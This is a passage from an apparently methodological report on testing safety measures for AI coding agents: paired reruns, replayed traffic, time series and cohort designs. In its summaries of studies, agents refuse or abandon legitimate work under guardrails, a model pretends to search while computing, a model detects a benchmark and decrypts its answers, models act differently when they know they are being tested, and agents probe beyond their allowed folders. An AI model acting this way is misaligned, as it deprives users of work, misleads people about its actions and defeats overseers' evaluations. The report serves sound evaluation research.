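The instructions did not forbid any of this. Askarbekuly and colleagues discarded the contaminated runs and gave each new run a fresh copy of the files with no shared history. They conclude that experimenters should build the environment to keep runs isolated rather than tell agents what to avoid. They also recommend checking an agent's memory, global settings and account-level data after every run.

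Fully clearing a repository's history is difficult. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to fix known bugs without seeing the real fixes. An agent could still retrieve a fix by its identifier after the researchers deleted git's references to it, so they also erased the underlying data. An automatic check then stopped 12 runs in which traces remained. A later audit of 386 run records found five in which the agent had opened an older change to the relevant files. Those changes belonged to the project's normal history, and removing them would have altered the task.

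Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state is often harder than erasing it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that code already has a way to return to an earlier version, but coding agents' memory systems don't use it. The example team would probably have to save its own copy of the agent's memory before the trial.

If the team uses resets as a washout, it should reset the agent's notes at the start of every block, even when the setting stays the same. Otherwise the agent would have older notes in some blocks than in others. Resetting also changes what the experiment measures. With weekly resets, the agent never has more than a week of notes, so the estimate leaves out anything the agent would learn over several months of constant review.

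Without resets, notes from on-weeks keep helping the agent in off-weeks, as in the reversal design. If a note never stops helping, no burn-in can recover the missing part of the effect. Hu and Wager explicitly exclude effects that persist or accumulate in this way.

### When carryover is part of the effect

Sometimes the reason to adopt a measure is that the agent learns from it. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in a repository with two interchangeable login modules. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code indicated which. In new sessions, agents without memory always picked the wrong module, while agents with a record of the decision from an earlier session never did. The result was the same for a frontier model and a smaller one. The test was small and was designed so that only memory could supply the answer, so the size of the effect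 won't carry over to ordinary work. But if the second-model review leads the example agent to write similar notes, a washout would erase a real benefit.

Users learn too, and their learning can hide an improvement. Hannah Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example with two writing assistants. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the better one succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the weaker one on 30%. The better assistant's answers encourage people to make difficult requests more often, so its overall success rate is 81%, compared with 87% for the weaker one.

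The same could happen with the review. The example agent from earlier makes out-of-scope changes in 5% of bug fixes and 14% of refactoring jobs, and refactoring is a third of its work, so its overall rate is 8%. If the review cuts those rates to 3% and 10%, the overall rate falls to 5.3%. But if engineers then trust the agent with more refactoring, until it makes up two-thirds of the work, the overall rate rises to 7.7%. That is almost the same as before the review, even though the review made the agent safer at both kinds of task.

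Li distinguishes the effect on a fixed set of requests from the effect on the requests that each system attracts. A switchback with short blocks will mostly estimate something close to the 2.7-point effect on the original mix of requests, because users' habits take longer than a week to change. A permanent rollout would eventually produce the 0.3-point effect. Dropping the start of each block as a burn-in gives more weight to the days when users have had time to adapt, so it can change which effect is estimated as well as reduce the bias.

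Both numbers are valid, but the team should decide beforehand which one it wants. To learn whether the review makes a given job safer, it should compare failure rates within each type of task. To predict how many out-of-scope changes to expect next year, it also has to account for the change in habits, which weekly switches can't measure because it takes months. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests alongside the results for each type, which would at least let the team see whether the engineers had started to give the agent harder work.

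## Rerunning the same tasks with and without the measure

In a switchback, notes and damaged files carry over from one block to the next because the on-blocks and off-blocks share one history. A team can often avoid this by saving the agent's files, memory and settings and restoring them later, which a doctor can't do with a patient. In a paired rerun, the team runs the same task from the same saved state with and without the measure.

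This comes close to observing both potential outcomes. The two runs still differ by chance, because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so each task $i$ has a probability of failure under each condition. Reruns estimate the average difference between those probabilities over $n$ tasks:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[p_i(\text{on}) - p_i(\text{off})\right]$$

Reruns estimate the effect on single tasks, not $\tau$. In the switchback example, half of the review's 4-point effect came through a cleaner codebase and better notes, so reruns from states saved before the review began would show only the other 2 points.

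### Restoring the starting point

The example team might draw 200 tasks at random from the last three months of its logs. The sample has to include tasks that went well, since the review could also cause failures. For each task, the team restores the repository, including uncommitted files, and the agent's memory to their state when the request arrived. Both runs use the same model version, tools and instructions. Each run gets its own container, an isolated software environment, with no write access to live systems, so that a rerun can't email a customer a second time. The team does the two runs close together and in random order, so that a change at the vendor is unlikely to favor either condition.

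A restored environment can cause failures unrelated to the agent. Renor (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, prepared 129 coding tasks for a paired test and first tried the known correct solution to each, but only 37 passed. Adding missing software raised the number to 68, and installing compatible library versions raised it to 105. Without this check, 92 tasks would have counted as failures under both conditions, however good the agent was.

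When rerunning old tasks, it is easy to forget that the agent can read the computer's real date. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* replayed five past failures in copies of a repository, with and without the fix for each, three times per condition. The files came from earlier dates, but the agent, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw the real date of 19 October 2026, which made old deadlines in the files look imminent. One of the repository's rules tells the agent to stop and ask before non-essential work when a deadline is close, so it declined the task in all six runs of one scenario and in one run of another. The paper recommends faking the system clock in future replays.

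Both copies of the repository in these replays had the same neutral commit message, so the agent couldn't tell from its history which condition it was in. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about \$3.55 in total.

### Comparing pairs

Suppose the example team runs each of its 200 tasks once under each condition and gets these results:

| | Out of scope with review | In scope with review |
|---|---|---|
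| **Out of scope without review** | 4 | 12 |
| **In scope without review** | 6 | 178 |

Without the review, 16 tasks (8%) include an out-of-scope change, and with it 10 (5%) do. Write $b$ for the 12 tasks that failed only without the review and $c$ for the 6 that failed only with it. The estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\delta = \frac{c-b}{n} = -3 \text{ points}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 2.1 \text{ points}$$

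McNemar's test uses only the 18 tasks whose outcome differed between the two runs. If the review has no effect on any task, the two runs of each task are interchangeable, so each of those differences is equally likely to go either way. The chance of at least 12 heads in 18 coin tosses is 0.119, so the two-sided p-value is 0.24. The estimate matches the true effect in the running example, but the evidence for an effect is weak.

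Pairing reduces the standard error only modestly here, to 2.1 points from the 2.5 that two separate samples of 200 tasks would give. It removes the variation due to task difficulty, but not the chance variation between two runs of the same task.

Running each task several times reduces that variation. The team takes the share of a task's runs that failed with the review, subtracts the share that failed without it, and averages these differences over tasks. With $R$ runs per condition, the variance of the result is

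$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\delta) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_\delta^2 + \frac{v}{R}\right)$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the variance of the true effect from task to task and $v$ is the chance variance of a single run, averaged over tasks and added up over the two conditions. More runs shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. A team with plenty of tasks should therefore spend most of its budget on new ones. It still needs some repeats under the same condition, because those show how noisy the agent is. And three runs of one task don't count as three independent pairs.

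A team that can save the agent's state in the middle of a task can measure the effect more precisely. If the agent doesn't know about the reviewer, the review makes no difference until it blocks something, so the team can run all 200 tasks without the review and ask the second model afterward which commands it would have blocked. Suppose it would have blocked something in 20 tasks. The team returns to those points and continues each task four times with the command blocked and four times with it allowed. If 55% of the allowed continuations and 25% of the blocked ones end out of scope, the effect is $20 \times (-0.30)/200$, or −3 points again. If those rates are the same for all 20 tasks, the standard error is about 1.0 point, less than half of what it was. The other 180 tasks add no noise because the review would not have changed them.

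### Run-to-run noise

Renor tested a reminder for a small coding agent built on Google's Gemma 4 model. When the agent's conversation grows too long, its software cuts earlier material, including what the agent has learned about the code. The reminder automatically put the latest finding back. Across 98 tasks, the agent solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without it. It solved six tasks only with the reminder and seven only without it (McNemar's test, p = 1.0). The 95% interval for the effect runs from −8.3 to +6.3 percentage points.

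Renor fixed most of the rules in advance, but settled on the main outcome five minutes before the first results came in, a documented departure from the original plan. Renor also added the last 50 tasks after seeing the results of the first 48. The reminder led by 29 to 25 in the first 48 tasks and trailed by 18 to 23 in the last 50. Whether a team kept the reminder might therefore have depended on which of the two sets it ran.

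In the most useful part of the study, Renor ran the first 48 tasks twice without the reminder, and 9 of them (19%) changed outcome. The number solved rose from 25 to 28, a gain of 6 percentage points, even though the setup was the same. In the test of the reminder, 13% of outcomes differed between the two conditions, so adding the reminder changed no more outcomes than repeating the tasks did.

The noise can be much larger when the outcome is a count. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for attacks on an agent and recorded 1 suspicious finding without a guardrail and 4 with it, from one run each, which they describe as a fourfold increase. But when they ran a single unchanged configuration with five different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices), it produced 16, 0, 1, 4 and 2 findings. These counts average 4.6. If the findings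 were independent events, the variance would also be about 4.6, but it is 43. The difference between 1 and 4 is therefore no evidence that the guardrail increased or reduced the number of findings.

### Rerunning only the failures

Teams often test a new measure on the tasks that went wrong. The example team might rerun last week's 28 out-of-scope tasks with the review. If 19 now stay in scope, the review seems to have fixed about two-thirds of the 28.

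Some would have stayed in scope anyway. A task with failure probability $p$ fails twice in a row with probability $p^2$, so the chance that a failed task fails again, with no measure at all, is

$$P(\text{fails again} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}$$

Suppose a tenth of the agent's tasks have a 50% risk of an out-of-scope change and the rest have a 3.3% risk, which averages to 8%. The formula gives a failed task a $0.026/0.08$, or about 33%, chance of failing again, so 19 of the 28 failed tasks would stay in scope on a plain repeat. This is regression to the mean again, within tasks instead of weeks. In Renor's repeat, the agent succeeded on 6 of the 23 tasks it had failed the first time.

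The remedy is to rerun the failed tasks with and without the measure and ignore the original runs. This gives a fair estimate of the measure's effect on tasks of this kind, but it can't reveal new failures the measure causes in tasks that used to go well.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* shows how much it matters to run the tasks without the measure too. Sonnet 5.5 completed four of the five replayed scenarios, and with the fixes in place, none of those four failures happened again. Without the fixes, only one did. The agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without the fix, and the fix, an automatic check, prevented this in both runs that finished.

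Chance could explain the other three, but so could other factors, most importantly that the original mistakes involved different models. Three clean runs also don't show that a failure has gone away, since a failure that occurs in 63% of runs would still be absent from all three 5% of the time. The runs barely tested two of the fixes. For example, one blocks a destructive command that the agent never tried to run.

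Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, report a much larger drop. AIR checks for harm after each step an agent takes, directs the agent to repair any harm, and then has it write a rule that blocks similar plans in future. In one experiment, a coding agent attempted the same 100 risky tasks in three rounds. It caused 54 incidents in the first round, which had no rules, 6 in the second and none in the third, as the number of rules grew to nine. An agent in a simulated household went from 67 incidents to 5 and then 2.

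All three rounds used the same 100 tasks, and the paper reports no repeat without the rules. Chance still can't explain the result, because Xiao and colleagues reran every task, not just the 54 that had gone wrong. A repeat without the rules would be about as likely to produce more incidents as fewer, and the two counts would rarely differ by more than 14. So the rules almost certainly prevented most of the incidents.

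It is less clear how well the rules would work on other tasks, because AIR generated them in response to these same incidents. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rules generalize beyond individual tasks. Nine rules did cover 54 incidents, but Xiao and colleagues also note that the coding tasks within each risk category are very similar. The rounds also don't show how much legitimate work the rules would block. In separate tests, no safe tasks were mistaken for incidents, but those tests didn't measure how often the rules blocked legitimate work, and they didn't include the coding agent.

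Repeating the tasks without rules would also help interpret AIR's results for individual incidents. For one type of programming bug, the agent produced the bug in 30 tasks and AIR detected it in 19, yet Xiao and colleagues count 25 as successfully prevented from recurring. Rules written for other tasks may have covered the extra six. But the researchers also say that the agent often doesn't produce this bug when asked to, so some of those successes may be runs in which it didn't appear.

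### Testing rules on new tasks

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2027) turned 461 records of misbehavior, from 282 tasks, into 15 guardrails that a coding agent loads as written instructions. They then tested Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 4.5, on 100 tasks that had not been used to write the guardrails. They ran each task three times with the guardrails and three times without, using a fresh container each time.

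The agent misbehaved in 207 of 300 runs without the guardrails and 80 of 300 with them, a drop of 42 percentage points (95% interval 33 to 52). Dai and Wang calculated the interval from whole tasks, so it doesn't treat three runs of one task as independent. Misbehavior occurred only without the guardrails in 41 tasks and only with them in 3. McNemar's test on these counts gives a p-value of about two in a billion.

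The guardrails also made the agent overcautious. It refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of the 300 guarded runs and in none of the unguarded runs. The share of runs in which it finished all the legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%. The interval for that change runs from −17 to +3 points, so a serious loss is possible. Even so, the share of runs in which the agent finished all the legitimate work without misbehaving rose from 22% to 35%.

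The three reviewers could tell which runs had the guardrails because the instructions appeared in the records. Their close agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias. Such a bias might have exaggerated the effect, but it could hardly have produced a split of 41 to 3.

A more important limit is that every task contained a step designed to provoke misbehavior, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The example agent meets such steps much less often, so the guardrails would have fewer failures to prevent. All the test runs also used the same codebase, which may have been familiar even though the tasks were new. These runs are still much better evidence than a rerun of the incidents that inspired the rules.

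### Replaying production traffic

Drawing tasks from live logs avoids artificially difficult tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses its logs to predict a model's behavior before release. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next response. Automated graders count instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the same graders measure the real rates after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations.

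The replay correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a kind of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common. It was worse at estimating the rates, and for GPT-5.4 its estimates were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted.

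Williams and colleagues found the cause of such misses by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from chance or the replay environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its contribution, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

The example team can run the same check by rerunning its 200 tasks without the review and comparing the results with the original logs. If the agent made out-of-scope changes in 16 tasks the first time and makes them in 3 on the rerun, something in the restored environment is probably wrong. Such errors don't always cancel out, even though they affect both conditions. If the agent usually makes out-of-scope changes after a service times out, and services never time out in the container, the review will have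 little to prevent and will look useless.

Many tasks depend on outside systems that the team can't restore, so a simulator has to stand in for them. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool responses in about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. When the simulator had access to the original record, the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services, a second model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. But a plausible response may still differ from the one the real system would have given. The original record also helps less once the agent takes a different path, which is likely after a command is blocked. The simulation may therefore be least reliable in the runs that matter most for testing the review.

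Rerunning tasks from logs also keeps the users' messages fixed. An engineer who sees a blocked command might reply "go ahead, I asked for that" or write a narrower request next time, but the log contains neither response. Logs leave out tasks that people never gave the agent. If the engineers have stopped trusting it with database migrations, a sample of its logs will include none, even if the review would make migrations safe enough to delegate.

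The team could capture some of the longer-term effects by replaying a whole week of tasks in order in two copies of the system, letting files and memory accumulate in each. But later requests depend on what the agent actually did that week, so they make less sense as the copies diverge from it. Each week also yields only one pair of runs to compare.

### Agents that recognize a test

The agent may notice that a rerun is a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answers. Anthropic also reports that its later model Mythos 5 shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always mention it, so reading the agent's reasoning won't reliably reveal whether it has noticed.

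It is less certain how much this awareness changes behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, but notes that Anthropic doesn't report the size or direction of the effect. One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a tempting shortcut in 34% of runs of a task, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1. The result is tentative and comes from a single task.

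Suppose the example agent recognizes the reruns and makes out-of-scope changes in only 2% of tasks without the review. If the review prevents the same proportion of these changes as in live work, the rate falls to 1.25%, and the estimated effect is 0.75 percentage points instead of 3. The review's messages could also reveal the test if they look like part of an experiment. The agent would then be more careful only when the review was on, and the effect would look too large.

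Using real requests considerably reduces the risk that the agent will recognize a rerun as a test. Williams and colleagues had a model sort records into tests and ordinary use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A coding agent has more to notice than a chatbot does, such as a missing network connection or file dates that don't match the clock. The example team can have a separate model sort records from its live system and from reruns under each condition in the same way. If that model can tell the reruns from live work, the agent may be able to as well.

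## Checks of non-randomized designs against randomized ones

A team that has already switched its measure on may only be able to use a before-and-after comparison or an interrupted time series. How far to trust the result is partly an empirical question. Researchers in medicine and education have studied it through within-study comparisons, in which they take an intervention that a randomized trial has tested, analyze it again with a weaker design, and compare the two results.

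### Discarding the control group

The simplest version takes a completed trial, throws away the control group and analyzes the treated group as a time series. Write $\bar Y_1$ for the treated group's average after the start date, $\bar Y_0$ for the control group's average over the same period, and $P$ for the average that the treated group's earlier trend predicts. The trial estimates the effect as $\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0$, and the time series estimates it as $\bar Y_1 - P$. The gap between the two estimates is

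$$(\bar Y_1 - P) - (\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0) = \bar Y_0 - P$$

The treated group's results cancel, leaving a direct test of the projection, because $\bar Y_0$ measures what happened to people who never received the intervention.

Both $\bar Y_0$ and $P$ contain sampling error, so a single comparison can show agreement or disagreement by luck.

### Single time series

In *A reanalysis of cluster randomized trials showed interrupted time-series studies were valuable* (2015), Fretheim, Zhang and colleagues looked for trials that had randomized whole clinics, hospitals or care homes and had recorded outcomes repeatedly before and after the intervention began. Of 524 candidates, 89 looked usable, and eight provided suitable data, enough for nine comparisons. The researchers covered the published results with sticky notes and tried not to learn them until they had finished their analysis. They fitted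 a segmented regression to the treated group and took the gap between the two lines halfway through the follow-up as the effect.

In eight of the nine comparisons, the 95% intervals from the time series and the trial overlapped. The group's 2013 reanalysis of a single trial also found agreement between the two designs.

Overlap is a lenient standard, however, because a wide enough interval overlaps almost anything. Five of the nine comparisons had only three to five readings before the start, and Fretheim and colleagues consider fewer than six probably too few. The other four are more informative:

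| Intervention | Readings before / after | Time series compared with trial |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts about problems missing from medical records | 26 / 26 | Similar effect |
| Visits and reminders to doctors about blood pressure drugs | 12 / 12 | Similar effect |
| Chest pain units in hospitals | 11 / 11 | Clear fall in admissions; the trial found no clear effect |
| Messages to doctors about diabetes tests | 24 / 35 | Apparent benefit, which also appeared in the control group |

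Fretheim and colleagues count the study of chest pain units as a case where the two designs agree. In the time series, admissions fell by 5.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.0), while in the trial they rose by 1.5 points (95% interval from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 5.8). The intervals overlap, but if the two estimates were independent, the gap between them would be 2.3 standard errors. A manager relying on the time series would have kept the units, though the trial gave no reason to.

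It isn't clear which estimate is closer to the truth. Before the units opened, admissions were rising slightly in the treated hospitals and falling slightly in the others, and the conventional trial analysis doesn't account for those trends. But a projection from 11 readings is weak evidence to weigh against a randomized control group.

The diabetes trial is the clearest failure. The share of patients meeting a blood-sugar target had been falling, and it stopped falling when the messages began. The same thing happened in practices that received no messages, so anyone looking only at the treated practices would have credited the messages for a change that occurred without them. Fretheim and colleagues could not explain why. This was the longest of the nine series, so the failure wasn't due to a shortage of readings.

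Both cases where the two designs agreed involved an immediate jump. Doctors recorded many more missing problems as soon as the alerts began, and the effect then waned, probably because they had worked through a backlog. The conventional trial analysis would have missed the waning, which is a good reason to plot the readings over time even in a randomized test.

A result from Oregon is more discouraging. In a 2019 paper, Baicker and Svoronos used Oregon's health insurance lottery, in which the state drew names from a waiting list for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. They found that a single time series without a control group would have produced large, statistically significant estimates with the wrong sign. Svoronos made two within-study comparisons of such time series in a related work, *Evaluating Health Interventions Over Time*.

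These checks are too few to give a reliable failure rate. But only two of the four informative comparisons showed clear agreement, and together with the Oregon result, that is a poor record for a design many teams would consider careful.

A single time series can be convincing when the effect is large, sudden and reversible. *False Dichotomies and Health Policy Research Designs* describes New Hampshire's decision to pay for only three drugs per Medicaid patient. Among patients who took several drugs, prescriptions immediately fell by half. About a year later the state replaced the limit with a \$1 charge per prescription, and use promptly rose to just below its old level. Little besides the limit could explain both changes.

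### Adding a comparison series

Comparative time series have a better record of matching randomized results. The analyst projects the earlier trends of the treated group and an untreated comparison group, measures how far each group departs from its projection, and subtracts the comparison group's departure from the treated group's. The comparison group doesn't have to be formed at random, or even be similar to the treated group, as long as outside events would change both by the same amount.

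St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg (2014), in *Examining the Internal Validity and Statistical Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, kept the treated schools from a randomized education trial and replaced the control group with other schools. With six readings before the program, their estimates of the program's effect were "extremely close" to the trial's, whether or not the researchers matched the comparison schools to the treated ones.

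*The Validity and Precision of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* (2016), by the same three researchers, extended the check to three trials. The design worked well where the earlier trends were steady. Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, report that the estimates for two of the trials came within 0.02 standard deviations of the trial result, using the standard deviation of school averages. The estimates for the third trial, where the earlier trends were erratic, were far off.

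Later checks have generally found little bias. Sims and colleagues reanalyzed four English trials and found an average bias of 0.03 school-level standard deviations. *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design* combines 12 such checks, two of which used a strong non-randomized benchmark instead of a trial. The average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 standard deviations, and all but one of the studies came within 0.10 of their benchmark, so large errors in opposite directions weren't canceling out.

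But the effects of school programs are small too. The four English trials estimated effects between 0 and 0.26 school-level standard deviations, so a bias of 0.10 could hide some effects or double others. These benchmark estimates were also noisy, with standard errors of at least 0.10, and none was statistically significant. Sims and colleagues therefore rely on the average across comparisons rather than on any single one.

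This record also doesn't transfer easily to a single agent. Sims and colleagues had between 2,269 and 7,228 comparison schools per trial, with national exam results for all of them. The example team's nearest equivalent is the agent's error rate in tasks where it only answers a question, which is a much weaker basis for comparison.

### Why the checks disagree

The timing of the intervention probably accounts for part of the difference. Trial organizers normally set a start date in advance, so the treated clinics in Fretheim and colleagues' data were not especially likely to be at their worst when the program began. In Oregon, people chose when to join the waiting list, and people often seek insurance when they expect to need care. If their use of care was unusual just before the lottery, the winners' earlier trend would have predicted their later use poorly. The lottery losers had signed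 up at the same time, so comparing winners with losers removes the problem.

A team that launches its review after a bad week is in a situation more like Oregon's than the clinics'. In the ten-week example, one bad reading before the launch moved the estimated change in level from −0.6 to −7.0 points. The good results for time series in trials therefore don't apply to measures that teams add in response to failures.

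*Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* points out that a highly publicized incident often leads to several reforms at roughly the same time, and a single time series can't separate their effects. Several reforms coincided in this way when X restricted Grok's images.

A longer baseline helps only if the analyst models its trend correctly. St. Clair, Cook and Hallberg found that extra readings can otherwise increase the bias. Suppose the example agent's failure rate falls steadily from 13.5% to 8% over 12 weeks as engineers improve its instructions, then stays at 8% for another 12. The team switches the review on, and the rate drops to 5% for the next 12 weeks. A straight line fitted to all 24 earlier weeks predicts an average of 5.2% for the follow-up, so the review appears to have lowered the rate by only 0.2 points. A line fitted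 to just the last 12 weeks before the review is flat at 8% and gives the correct reduction of 3 points.

The team should therefore plot the earlier readings and choose the model before the review starts.

In the diabetes trial, subtracting the control practices' readings made the time series result agree with the trial's. For the chest pain units, the same subtraction moved the estimate further from the trial's, from a fall of 5.2 points to a fall of 8.1, because the two groups of hospitals had different trends beforehand.

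### From one deployment to others

Suppose the example team avoids these problems with a randomized n-of-1 trial and finds that the review cuts its failure rate by three points. A company with different code, users and tools couldn't predict its own results from that finding. The natural next step is to run the same trial in several deployments and pool the results, as medical researchers do with n-of-1 trials in different patients.

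The usual method is a hierarchical model. It treats each deployment's true effect, $\tau_i$, as a draw from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\omega^2$. The trial in deployment $i$ then gives an estimate $\hat\tau_i$, which differs from $\tau_i$ by a sampling error with variance $s^2$. There are now two sources of information about $\tau_i$: the deployment's own trial and the average of all the trials. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

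$$\tilde\tau_i = w\,\hat\tau_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + s^2}$$

Suppose five companies each test the review for six weeks on and six weeks off, with a standard error of 1.4 points, so $s^2 \approx 2$. Their estimates average −3 points and have a variance of 5. Sampling error accounts for 2 of that 5, which leaves $\omega^2 = 3$ for real differences between deployments. The weight is therefore $3/5$, and each estimate moves two-fifths of the way toward the average:

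| Deployment | Own estimate (points) | Pooled estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −4.8 |
| B | −4 | −3.6 |
| C | −3 | −3.0 |
| D | −2 | −2.4 |
| E | 0 | −1.2 |

Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it corrects for regression to the mean among the deployments. Company E shouldn't conclude that the review is useless there just because its own trial showed no effect. Its pooled estimate is a drop of 1.2 points, though the standard deviation of 1.1 makes this very uncertain.

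For a sixth company that hasn't run a trial, the best prediction is −3 points. The variance of the prediction error is the variance between deployments plus the variance of the error in the average, $3 + 5/5 = 4$, so the standard deviation is 2 points. These figures imply about a 7% chance that the review wouldn't help the sixth company. The real chance is higher, because five deployments give only a rough estimate of $\omega$. Running the five trials for much longer would barely reduce the uncertainty, because the standard deviation would still be 1.9 with no sampling error.

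If the sixth company had only deployment C's result, the variance would be $2\omega^2 + s^2 = 8$, because both deployments may differ from the average and C's trial has its own error. The standard deviation would be 2.8 points around a predicted drop of 3. The company couldn't estimate $\omega$ from a single trial, so it wouldn't know how uncertain its prediction was.

Pooling also assumes that the pooled deployments resemble those the team wants to predict. If only companies with a drop of at least three points publish their results, the average covers only A, B and C and is −4.3. And if all five agents run on the same vendor's model, the team can't tell from their results how the review would work with another model. The SAMSON statin trial could pool 60 people who all followed one protocol, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as an out-of-scope change.

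### Following a cohort of agents

In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) propose studying many agents the way epidemiologists study people in a cohort study, where researchers follow a defined group over time, record what its members do and see who later comes to harm. Jiang and Colditz treat each agent as a person, its underlying model as its genes and the number of tasks it has completed as its age. They assign every agent the same tasks but don't manipulate its behavior, arguing that an agent told to be curious would show only that it follows instructions.

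The first cohort had 200 agents built on nine models from five developers. Each agent did 18 data-analysis tasks in a simulated workplace and kept a notebook from one task to the next. An agent counted as "curious" on a task if it opened a file in its task folder that the task didn't need, and as "probing" if it went further, for example by searching outside the folder or trying something the system blocked. Agents were curious in 23% of the 3,600 tasks and probing in 18%.

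Jiang and Colditz found that the odds of probing were 1.96 times as high (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55) if the agent had been curious earlier in the same task, after adjusting for the model, the task and how far the agent had got. If curiosity causes probing, preventing curiosity would avoid about a quarter of the probing (5% to 38%). They counted curiosity only when it came before the probing, which avoids the immortal-time bias in Deng's comparison of warned and unwarned tasks.

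In the second cohort, 106 agents did 20 tasks each, and 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. The exposure was checking the data before deciding how to analyze it. For each standard deviation increase in how often an agent had checked on earlier tasks, the odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next task were 0.82 times as high (0.67 to 0.98). If every agent had checked as often as the top quarter, the number of wrong or missing answers would have been an estimated 7% lower (0% to 14%), again assuming the association is causal.

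That assumption is doubtful in the first cohort. Being stuck may cause an agent to open extra files and then to search outside its folder. Adjusting for the model and the task doesn't remove this problem, because one agent can get stuck on a task that another finishes easily. Jiang and Colditz suggest limiting which files an agent can open, but if being stuck is the cause, the limit might do nothing or might make the agent search outside its folder sooner. They acknowledge they can't rule out such unmeasured causes.

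The comparison with smoking is also imperfect, because researchers couldn't assign people to smoke but can easily restrict file access for a random 100 of 200 agents. That experiment wouldn't measure natural curiosity, but it would test whether the restriction works, which is what a team considering it needs to know.

Jiang and Colditz also found that when two agents with the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. They take this as evidence of differences between agents. But Renor saw 19% of outcomes change when repeating tasks with a single unchanged setup, so chance variation between runs could produce such a figure without any lasting difference between agents.

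A cohort can add to a randomized test in one place by showing how other deployments differ. Suppose the example team's trial shows that the review lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3% on bug fixes and from 14% to 10% on refactoring. A cohort of live deployments might show that refactoring makes up 10% of the work at one company and 60% at another. The expected reduction is $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.2$ percentage points at the first company and $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 4 = 3.2$ at the second.

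Jiang and Colditz's cohorts couldn't supply those figures. The cohorts used different models, but every agent did the same tasks in the same simulated workplace, and this calculation needs data from many real workplaces. The calculation also assumes that the review works equally well on a given type of task in every workplace. To check that, at least a few of the other companies would have to switch the review on and off at random.

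## Planning a test: sample size, rare incidents, stopping rules and registration

A randomized test on one deployment takes months and involves many choices that could bias the result. The team should make these choices before the first block, while nobody knows which ones would favor the measure. The plan here is for the example agent's second-model review and assumes that constant review would cut the failure rate from 8% to 4%.

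### A protocol for the example agent

| Part of the plan | Choice |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Failure rate with the review always on minus the rate with it always off, Tuesday to Friday |
| Primary outcome | Share of tasks that leave any unrequested difference in files or systems |
| Costs | Share of tasks completed, median time per task, share of tasks the agent refuses or abandons |
| Unit | The whole deployment |
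| Blocks | 20 blocks of seven days, each starting on a Saturday; drop the first three days |
| Randomization | Software draws the order within each of ten pairs and hides the schedule from the engineers |
| Scoring | Two graders see only the request and the final files, in random order, after the last block |
| Analysis | Average the ten differences and run the randomization test on their signs |
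| Decision rule | Keep the review if p is below 0.05 in its favor and no cost exceeds its limit |

With a Saturday start, the three days dropped to let carryover fade are the weekend and Monday, which leaves four ordinary working days. The team learns little about weekends, but this is probably worthwhile when most large jobs arrive on weekdays.

The plan needs limits on the review's side effects because a review can reduce failures by making the agent do less, as Dai and Wang's guardrails partly did. Suppose the agent completes 80% of its tasks and the team will accept a loss of up to five percentage points. If weekly completion rates vary by 2 points and the review doesn't actually lower them, ten pairs have about a 90% chance of ruling out a loss that large. With a limit of three points, the chance is only about 55%, so a stricter limit needs a longer test.

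The team should also decide what to do if the result is inconclusive. It might reasonably keep running a review that needs few resources and has no visible drawbacks, but might drop one that doubles the time per task.

### How long the test takes

Each block keeps four days, or 200 tasks. Suppose the true rate varies from block to block with a standard deviation of 2 points. In squared percentage points, the variance of the difference within a pair is

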